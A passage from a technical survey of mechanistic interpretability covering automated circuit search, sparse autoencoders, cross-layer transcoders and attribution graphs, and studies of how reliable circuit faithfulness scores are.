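| Simple syllogism | 108 edges (7,682) | Not reached with 3,000 edges | 290 edges (2,446) |

ACDC found the smallest circuit for nine of the ten behaviours compared, and EAP-IG used by far the least compute. The compute reported for MechRL also excludes about 600,000 runs for the original training, and the extra training took about 40,000 more for each new behaviour. Khadka therefore doesn't claim that MechRL saves compute, only that a program can learn a way of searching that carries over to new behaviours.

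Even that depends on EAP-IG, which first ranks the edges and reduces the graph to 3,000 candidates. Between 30 and 50 percent of the edges the program kept would not have been in an EAP-IG circuit of the same size, and deleting those edges lowered faithfulness for nine of the ten behaviours. But Khadka had to leave out induction, because finding a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 small required a pool of about 16,000 candidates.

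Other work in 2026 made the existing methods easier to use together. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) released CircuitKIT, a software library with thirteen search algorithms, including ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG. Researchers had published each method as separate code with its own kind of ablation, which made scores hard to compare. CircuitKIT stores every result in the same format, runs six checks on it and passes it to tools that prune, edit or retrain the model. Seven of the algorithms are still experimental, and the team has validated those only on the indirect-object task in GPT-2.

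Most search methods need a corrupted version of every prompt. These are easy to write for the indirect-object task but not for an arbitrary set of questions. CircuitKIT can build the prompt pairs from templates, and two of its algorithms need only the original prompts.

### What a subgraph leaves unexplained

A search returns a list of components and connections that matter for the chosen prompts, but it doesn't identify what the components compute. Conmy and colleagues left that to the researcher, and Khadka likewise claims to automate only the search.

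The results of an automated search can still suggest where to look. Mathwin and colleagues ran ACDC on prompts such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which GPT-2 small should continue with "he". In the resulting graph, information about the name moved to the position of the word "is", and from there to the heads that produce the answer. Few people would have guessed that "is" mattered. The researchers then confirmed in ordinary runs that the heads attended to the expected words, and tested the route with further patching. The graph doesn't show how the model infers a gender from a name.

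Some of the missing information depends on how finely researchers divide the model. In the Python task, a manual study had found one attention head doing two jobs at different positions in the text. To save time, Conmy and colleagues used one set of nodes per head for all positions, so ACDC could not separate the two jobs. A finer graph would have fixed this, but more detail does not resolve every ambiguity. For example, a one-layer network that adds numbers with the Clock algorithm can have the same graph of heads and MLPs as one that uses the Pizza algorithm.

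Large circuits are also hard to interpret. Bhaskar and colleagues found circuits in CodeLlama that contained less than 0.04 percent of the model's edges, but they examined only a small region of these circuits and left a full explanation to future work.

MIB has a separate contest for identifying what a component represents, in which researchers must propose a variable and say where the model stores it. For addition, the variable is whether to carry a one. Adding 17 and 25 requires a carry, while adding 30 and 47 doesn't. If the proposed location holds the carry, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search, which learns the location from such swaps, did best among the methods Mueller and colleagues tested. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the unprocessed dimensions of the activations. In this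 contest, too, a person has to supply the algorithm before the search can begin.

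## Learned features and attribution graphs, 2022 to 2025

Most automated searches return attention heads and whole MLPs, which take part in many unrelated behaviours. Neurons are smaller, but they are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated inputs. In a one-layer language model trained at Anthropic, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore trained additional networks to split activations into features, and used these features as the parts of circuits.

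### Storing more features than dimensions

Olah's team had proposed superposition in 2020 to explain polysemantic neurons, but could not check it directly because nobody knew the true features of InceptionV1. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, avoided this problem by inventing the features. They generated lists of numbers, x, in which each number stood for one feature. Each feature was 0 with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network compressed the list into fewer dimensions, h, and then tried to rebuild it:

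h = W·x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ·h + b)

loss = the sum, over all features, of importance · (x − x′)²

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. Without the ReLU, the network stored only the most important features, one for each dimension of h. With the ReLU, it did the same if the features were active most of the time. But if they were mostly 0, it stored extra features in directions that were not perpendicular to one another.

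For example, a network can store two features in one dimension by setting h = x1 − x2, and rebuild them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h):

| x1 | x2 | h | Rebuilt x1 | Rebuilt x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sharing works unless both features are active at once. If each is active on 5 percent of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on only 0.25 percent. Sharing therefore causes fewer errors than leaving one feature out, which would cause errors on 5 percent of inputs. If each is active on 80 percent of inputs, both are active on 64 percent, and sharing usually fails.

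Elhage and colleagues varied how important the features were and how often they were active. A feature switched abruptly between being absent, sharing a dimension and having one to itself. They also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature got:

fraction for feature i = |W_i|² / the sum, over all features j, of (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here W_i is the direction for feature i, and Ŵ_i is the same direction scaled to length 1. Each feature in the table gets 1/(1 + 1), or half a dimension. In networks given 400 equally important features but only 30 dimensions, the fractions clustered at values such as 1/2, 2/3 and 2/5, which correspond to features arranged in opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. The researchers suspected that some of this geometry was specific to their toy model.

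Because the researchers knew the features in advance, they could show that a trained network sometimes uses superposition. But they had chosen data for which superposition helps, and they thought it very unclear which results would apply to real networks. Superposition in language models remained a hypothesis, and some researchers disputed it in 2026.

### Separating features with a sparse autoencoder

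One possible solution was to train language models in which few neurons are active at once. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Monosemanticity* that they tried this and still got polysemantic neurons. To explain why, they consider a single neuron that is either on or off and four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only for A, the network can predict A's token with certainty but must otherwise guess among three, for an average loss of ¾ · ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron with two meanings, even where superposition is impossible.

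They instead left the language model unchanged and trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of features f, and the decoder uses the features to rebuild x:

f = ReLU(W_e·(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d·f + b_d

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ · (the sum of the features' activations)

Each column of W_d is a feature's direction and has length 1. The λ term, called an L1 penalty, encourages the autoencoder to use few features at a time. Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can rebuild the activations exactly as 3·(1, 0) + 4·(0, 1) or as 5·(0.6, 0.8). The features' activations add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so training favours the single feature.

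Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the researchers concentrated on one with 4,096. One of its features responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up only 0.13 percent of the training tokens, but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98 percent of those on which it was strongly active. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of languages, so researchers who looked only at neurons would have missed the feature. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a very similar feature, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two.

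The team also tested the feature's effect on the output. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When they held it at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, the model produced Arabic script instead. The autoencoder was trained only on the model's activations, not its predictions, so the training did not guarantee these effects. However, the team chose this feature partly because Arabic script is easy to define. They argued that the typical feature was interpretable too, but had found no single measure of whether an autoencoder was working.

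In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When the team held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The experiment showed that the feature can affect the output, though it used a level of activity that ordinary inputs don't produce.

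### Random networks and simple probes

Researchers cannot check millions of features by hand, so they commonly have a language model read text on which a feature is active and write an explanation of the feature. A model then uses the explanation to predict whether marked tokens in other examples activate the feature. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the feature's score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested these scores the way Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In the largest model, features from the trained and random versions scored similarly. Several other common measures, such as how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the activations, were often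 similar too. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower. As a control, the team gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance.

A random network has learned nothing, but the text it receives already has structure, because each word is rare and has the same embedding every time. The team suggests that the network may preserve or even amplify this structure, so that an autoencoder can find a feature for a particular word and a language model can easily explain it. In trained models, however, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, while in random models they continued to respond to one or a few tokens.

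This objection is serious for the scores but weaker for the features. Heap and colleagues accept that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, and they recommend random networks as a routine baseline. They also cite work on chess in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. The evidence for the Arabic feature is stronger than a high score, because removing the feature changed a trained model's predictions in the expected way.

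In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on its attempt to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. Simple linear probes did better than classifiers built from autoencoder features, which was one reason the team changed its strategy.

The best argument for autoencoders is that they can lead researchers to properties they had not considered, because autoencoders, unlike probes, need no labels. Comparing how well the two methods detect a known property doesn't measure this advantage. But the strength of the argument depends on what autoencoders find, and researchers still have to test each discovery in the original model.

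### From features to circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each autoencoder feature affected an output, much as EAP and EAP-IG do for connections between heads and MLPs. They then used the circuits they found this way to edit a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender. A person picked out the features unrelated to professions, and removing them made the classifier rely less on gender.

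A sparse autoencoder breaks down the activations at one point in a model, but not the computation between that point and the next. If an MLP lies between two features, the effect of one on the other depends on which of the MLP's neurons are active, so it changes with the input. A transcoder avoids this because it predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features stand in for the MLP's neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders in 2024 to draw graphs of the influences between features on a single prompt.

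Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this approach at Anthropic with a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream, x, at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. At layer n, the features a and the predicted MLP output ŷ are

a_n = JumpReLU(E_n·x_n)

ŷ_n = D_1→n·a_1 + D_2→n·a_2 + … + D_n→n·a_n

E_n is the encoder at layer n, and D_1→n is the decoder from layer 1 to layer n. JumpReLU turns every value below a threshold into zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimises

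the sum over layers of |ŷ_n − y_n|² + λ · the sum over features of tanh(c · |D_i| · a_i)

where y_n is the real MLP output, c is a constant and |D_i| is the combined length of everything feature i writes. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty depends more on how many features are active than on how strongly.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5 percent. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token, and an error of 21.7 percent.

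Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs simpler because their features write to several layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using a separate transcoder for each layer produced a graph with a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in the first layer. But merging can also hide steps that the model takes. The longer graph contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other, which the shorter one could not show.

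### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues first replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model with the transcoder's predictions. The altered model's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50 percent of test prompts, partly because errors accumulate from layer to layer. To study a particular prompt, they therefore made two further changes:

- They added error nodes, which supply the difference between the real MLP outputs and the predicted ones.
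- They froze the attention weights and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run.

The output on that prompt then matches the original exactly. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error nodes would make up the difference for any set of features.

With these quantities frozen, everything between one feature's output and another feature's input is linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

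edge = a_s · the sum over layers n of (d_s,nᵀ · J_n · e_t)

where a_s is the source's activation, d_s,n is the vector it writes at layer n, and e_t is the vector with which the target reads the stream. J_n combines every route from layer n to the target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The sum runs from the source's layer up to the last one before the target's.

A target's input is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose two features with activations of 4 and 3 connect to a target with weights of 0.5 and −0.2, and an error node contributes 0.3. The edges are 2, −0.6 and 0.3, so the target receives 1.7 and is active if its threshold is 1. Without the first feature, the input would be −0.3 and the target would be inactive.

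Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the team prunes the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total of all edges into the same node. The results form a matrix, A. The strength of a path is the product of its entries in A, and the total influence of each node on each other node, over paths of every length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. If a feature supplies half the input to the answer and gets 40 percent of its own input from a particular word, this path gives the word an influence of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. By default, the method keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the influence on the answer, and then the edges responsible for about 98 percent of what remains.

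This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. For a prompt that asked for an acronym, it left a graph of 55 nodes with a completeness score of 0.70. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for. A graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87. The researchers then label the features by reading text that activates them, and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes".

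Each graph covers only one prompt. Researchers could instead calculate one weight between each pair of features for all prompts. But millions of features share the residual stream, so features that are never active together can have large weights between them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these interference weights and say that avoiding them was their main reason for studying single prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tried adjusting each weight by how often its two features were active together. This removed many unrelated connections, but it handles inhibition badly, because a feature that always suppresses another is never active at the same time as the feature it suppresses.

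### Dallas, Texas and Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out the state first and then its capital, or learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated a group that the team labelled "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" groups then activated "say Austin" features, which raised the logit of "Austin". Dallas features also connected directly to Austin features.

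The team tested the graph by changing groups of features in the original model. They had chosen and labeled the groups before seeing the results. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "capital" features, the "say a capital" features weakened and the Texas features hardly changed. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made the model produce completions that were not capitals.

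To replace the intermediate step, they then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. They inhibited the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

This is similar to an interchange intervention, with the state as the intermediate variable. If the model had relied only on the direct association between Dallas and Austin, changing the state should not have produced "Sacramento".

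The experiment doesn't show how much each route normally contributes. The edits were also stronger than a simple swap of activations. The team inhibited features by setting them to negative multiples of their original values, and some other swaps needed unusually strong activations, particularly when the replacement was not a US state. We can conclude from the experiment that the model can use the state as an intermediate step, and that the Texas features are probably part of how it does so on this prompt.

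### Rhymes and sums

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began that line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model reworded the line to end with "habit". They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70 percent of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because the transcoder had missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

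For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. On the second path, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activated features for sums that end in 5. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. The two paths therefore seem real, but the description doesn't exactly predict the result of every edit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described carrying the one, which is not the method in the graph.

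Addition was an unusually good test because Ameisen and colleagues could check every feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. They had mislabelled several features when they relied on examples of text. For instance, they thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding 6 and 9. Labels for vaguer subjects, such as harmful requests, are probably less accurate.

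### Prompts that the graphs don't explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Many failures involve attention, because the graph records what information a head moves from one word to another but not why the head attends there. In one example, the text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", which the model should follow with "Sally". The graph connects the first "Sally" to the answer but leaves out the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which the analysis of induction heads had explained in 2021. The same problem affects multiple-choice questions. When the model correctly chose option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer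 to the letter "B" but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

Error nodes can also hide the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues studied why a model refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

The graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. For example, the model has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar people suppress them. An ordinary graph of a prompt about Michael Jordan would leave out the suppressed features, so the researchers had to find them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

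### A graph of a substitute model

The main difficulty is that an attribution graph describes the replacement model, and the original model may reach the same answer in another way. Even a transcoder that reproduced every MLP output on its training data could calculate those outputs differently and fail to match the MLP on other inputs. Ameisen and colleagues call the match between the two models' internal workings "mechanistic faithfulness", and they test it by changing features.

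On 20 prompts, the researchers compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the original model and in the model used to build the graph. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The differences grew considerably over later layers, so the graph is a better guide to nearby effects than to distant ones.

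Some experiments supporting individual graphs are also easier to pass than they seem. To change a feature, the researchers set the MLP outputs over a range of layers to altered values, then let the later layers recalculate with attention still frozen. If the graph has a direct edge from feature A to feature B, this procedure almost guarantees the predicted change in B because it uses the same weights as the graph. A more informative test is whether changing A then affects a later feature C and the answer as predicted. The researchers also often tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

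Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the original model's answer as their most important evidence. The change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is convincing because it happened in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. It supports the main steps of the explanation but not every feature and edge in the graph.

Researchers can also check the method by applying it to a mechanism that has already been studied. Anthropic's open-source tools for making attribution graphs make such checks easier for other groups. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small and examined the Greater-Than task, using the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien had studied this task in 2023 and identified MLP neurons that together lower the scores of years before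 the starting year and raise the scores of later ones.

Goodfire selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely answers, and measured how much each contributed to every possible year for about 100 starting years. Many of the features were clearly relevant, and some were active in ordinary text just before the larger number in a sequence. But the details differed from the earlier account:

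| Feature | Contribution to the answer |
|---|---|
| 425104 | Raised years above about 60, largely regardless of the starting year |
| 461858 | Active only for starting years from 06 to 14, and raised years from about 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | Contributed only when the starting year was 11, and raised years around 11 |
| 402486 | Raised small numbers and lowered large ones, which is the wrong way round for the task |
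| 399423 | Raised even numbers when the starting year was odd |

The even-number feature also activated before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons", so it may represent contrast more generally. It had no clear counterpart in the 2023 circuit, and the narrow features looked more like entries in a lookup table than a general comparison.

Goodfire considers the result a successful replication because the method found relevant features without the long series of experiments in the original study. That claim is fair for finding features, but the evidence that the method recovered the known mechanism is weaker. The researchers selected the features from a single prompt, and averaging over many prompts might have removed some of the odd ones. They also measured each feature's contribution separately, which ignores how features combine. The transcoder may also split a general comparison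 into many special cases because its training rewards features that are rarely active. In that case, the narrow features would reflect the transcoder more than GPT-2.

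## How far circuit scores can be trusted, 2024 to 2026

A circuit of attention heads and MLPs is part of the original model, unlike an attribution graph, which describes a substitute model. But to test whether a circuit is sufficient on its own, researchers have to replace the activations of everything outside it, so its faithfulness score depends partly on the replacements they choose. From 2024, several groups measured how much this choice affects the score, and others checked whether repeated circuit searches find the same circuit.

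### Six choices behind one score

Wang and colleagues reported that their indirect-object circuit kept 87 percent of GPT-2 small's logit difference. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) remeasured the circuit with small changes to the method. They describe an ablation by six choices: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or the edges between them, what to use as a replacement, which tokens to ablate at, whether to remove a signal or restore it, and whether to edit the circuit or everything outside it. No two of seven earlier studies had made the same six choices.

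| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Replace activations with those from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, though clearly so only for whole heads |
| Ignore which tokens each head is supposed to act on | Lower |
| Calculate the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only sentences in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than for the opposite order |
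| Average the percentages for single prompts instead of dividing one average by another | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as edges between heads at particular tokens, but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at those tokens, which fits the description better, the median score was well over 100 percent, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

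Arithmetic explains the last row of the table. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.75/2.05, or 85 percent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 500, which average 288. Prompts on which the model hardly prefers either name can therefore dominate an average of percentages.

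In the real data, a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, and even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. So an average of 87 percent can come from a circuit that overshoots on some prompts and falls short on others.

Circuit scores differ partly because different ablation methods test the circuit on different tasks. Setting activations outside the circuit to zero removes even the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to compute that too. Replacing those activations with their averages over similar sentences keeps this information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names.

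Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with the compiled program that computes the fraction of letters that are x. One edge carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, so the edge is needed only under zero ablation, which destroys the positions. Conmy and colleagues had used the circuits needed under zero ablation as the right answer, which is why ACDC seemed to do badly with activations from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuits needed with activations from other inputs, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered both compiled programs perfectly.

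Researchers who find different circuits may therefore both be right, but about different tasks. This doesn't apply to every row of the table, because the number of prompts averaged and the order of the arithmetic change the score without changing what researchers want to know about the model.

### Hypothesis tests for six circuits

A score is also hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three expectations about an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

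- Equivalence: the circuit should outscore the full model on about half of the prompts. It fails if the true share is clearly outside the range from 40 to 60 percent.
- Independence: after researchers ablate the circuit, the remaining model's scores should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: every edge should matter. To get a standard of comparison, the team added random paths to the circuit and removed one of the new edges each time. Removing a real edge should change the score more than 90 percent of these removals do.

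They applied the tests to two compiled programs and four circuits that researchers had found by hand in trained models:

| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of x's | Compiled program | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reversing a list | Compiled program | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python function descriptions | Small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
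| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test counts how often a circuit outscores the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that scores very slightly below the model on every prompt therefore fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest passes. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that there was no clear evidence against the circuit. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real fault.

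The minimality failures are easier to interpret. Removing about half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit, or about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, had little effect on faithfulness.

The four hand-found circuits did much better when Shi and colleagues compared them with random circuits. The two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits that contained 90 percent of the model. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing an equally large random circuit from the rest of the model. So these circuits are far from arbitrary, even though none meets the ideal.

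Strangely, in the two GPT-2 tasks, replacing every activation in the model with those from a corrupted prompt did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. This may be because a model with all its activations replaced processes only the corrupted prompt, while a partly edited model has to combine signals from two prompts. The effect disappeared with zero ablation.

### Circuits that change from one search to the next

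These studies took each circuit as given. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) asked how much a circuit depends on the prompts used to find it. A search averages each edge's patching effect over a set of prompts and keeps the edges with the largest averages. If the cut-off is 0.50 and two edges average 0.51 and 0.49, a slightly different set of prompts could reverse their order and change the circuit, even though the effects barely moved.

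The team drew 100 new data sets by sampling from the original prompts with replacement, and ran the whole search on each. They also paraphrased prompts and varied settings such as the kind of ablation. To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index:

overlap = number of edges in both circuits / number of edges in at least one

In GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, the circuits from EAP, EAP-IG and their variants were highly unstable under nearly every kind of change. The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges across both, so two 100-edge circuits that share 60 edges have an overlap of 60/140, or 0.43.

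Some of this instability exists even without approximation. Méloux and colleagues patched every edge on every prompt for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and found that an edge's effect varied widely between prompts. These measurements are exact, so the edge really does matter more for some sentences than for others. EAP and EAP-IG then add approximation errors, and the cut-off turns small differences in the averages into different lists of edges. A larger set of prompts would make the averages more reliable, but it wouldn't show whether the model handles all the sentences in the same way.

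Seth and colleagues, by contrast, report that EAP and EAP-IG give highly stable circuits across resampled data. Their CircuitKIT library stores scores for components and neurons, whereas Méloux and colleagues compared edges. That may explain the disagreement, because two circuits can contain the same heads but connect them differently.

Circuits with different edges can also share the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues found that copying circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges but were interchangeable. When they repeated their searches with newly drawn tokens of the same frequency, the new circuits again had different edges but did the same job. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement showed the same pattern. Low overlap therefore exaggerates how much the explanations disagree, at least on these tasks.

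Makou and colleagues recommend testing each circuit on the inputs used to find the others, and keeping the edges that appear in most of the repeated searches. The smallest accuracy difference this testing could reliably detect ranged from 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

The results also depended on scoring exactly the edges that the search had selected. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of any component that sends at least one selected edge. If a head has 300 outgoing edges and the search selects one, this practice adds 299 rejected edges to the circuit. In Makou and colleagues' experiments, this practice raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, which made weak circuits look good and hid the differences between them.

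### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers choosing among several circuits usually keep the most faithful one. Geng and colleagues tested whether the most faithful circuit is also the best. They compared only circuits of the same size, since larger circuits tend to preserve more of the model's behaviour.

For each circuit, they calculated faithfulness, F, on 100 prompts. Their main version was the negative of the KL divergence from the full model's predictions, so higher is better. They then measured behaviour, Q, on 100 other prompts as the share of the circuit's answers that matched the model's, including the model's mistakes. For Greater-Than, they counted any year later than the starting year. The circuit with the higher Q is the better one, and the score misranks the pair if

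Q(better) > Q(worse) but F(better) < F(worse)

They first made circuits without a search algorithm, by taking a published circuit and swapping between one part and three-quarters of its parts for the same number from outside it. They did this for four language-model tasks: indirect objects, Greater-Than, Python function descriptions and acronyms. When F used activations from other prompts as replacements, it misranked between 4.4 and 7.8 percent of the pairs on each task. A search algorithm cannot have caused these errors, because none was used to choose the circuits.

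They then ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns a mask over edges, 30 times on each task. The table shows the share of pairs that the score misranked, and how much lower Q was on average for the circuit it wrongly preferred:

| Method | Replacements from other prompts (%) | Loss in Q (points) | Averages (%) | Zero (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 1.8 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 1.1 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
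| ACDC | 20.6 | 0.9 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 2.0 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

Q always used activations from other prompts. The high rates when F used averages or zero therefore largely extend Miller and colleagues' finding that different ablations favor different circuits. The rates of 13.2 to 24.4 percent are more troubling, because F and Q used the same kind of replacement in those cases. They are still well below the roughly 50 percent expected from guessing if there were no ties.

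The losses in those cases were mostly small. Geng and colleagues tested each prompt with three sets of replacements, so on most of these tasks a difference of one point in Q is about three answers out of 300. They set no minimum difference for a misranking, so some of the cases may be due to chance. Other losses are too large for chance to explain. Among the circuits made without a search, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs on the language-model tasks involved a loss of at least five points.

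F also differs from Q in that it measures how far a circuit's probabilities diverge from the model's, while Q measures how often their answers match. Suppose a model always gives the right name a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1. Circuit A gives the right name a probability of 0.51 on every prompt, so all its answers match, but its divergence is 0.35. Circuit B copies the model exactly on 95 prompts out of 100 and gives the right name 0.4 on the other five, so only 95 percent of its answers match, but its average divergence is 0.03. By Geng and colleagues' definition, a score that ranks B higher has misranked the pair, although B is arguably the better copy. They acknowledge that the two measures can disagree. The overall misranking rate on the language-model tasks stayed between 16 and 18 percent when F used logit or probability differences instead of divergence.

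### Restoring the missing signals

Geng and colleagues attribute many misrankings to "context distortion", in which the components in a circuit keep computing during the test but some of their inputs come from replacements.

Suppose a unit in the circuit computes ReLU(a + b − 5), where a carries the answer and b comes from outside the circuit. On one prompt a is 3 and b is 4, so the unit outputs 2. If the researcher replaces b with its value from another prompt, which is 1, the unit outputs 0, even though the circuit still computes a correctly. Another circuit that uses a cruder method but doesn't depend on b would keep working and score higher.

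To test the explanation, the team selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits from the search results, half from the language-model tasks and half from InterpBench, a benchmark of models trained to carry out known computations. The two circuits in each pair had to differ in Q by at least half a point, and F had to misrank them on both sets of prompts. The team left the circuits unchanged but restored the full model's signals on some connections outside them. They tried up to 50 selections of connections for each pair and counted a success only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts.

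This reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 percent of the groups of connections was enough, typically the excluded inputs of a single component. The reversals included 49 of the 50 pairs whose original scores used activations from other prompts. Evidently, an activation that is normal for one prompt can still disrupt a circuit when it is processing a different prompt.

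The experiment is good evidence that the replacements contributed to the wrong preference, because nothing else changed. It is weaker evidence about how often they are the main cause, because the team chose persistent failures and had many attempts at each. A similar search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily restored signals reverse any ranking. Restored signals can also give a circuit information it would never have computed itself, so Geng and colleagues treat the procedure as a diagnosis rather than a better score.

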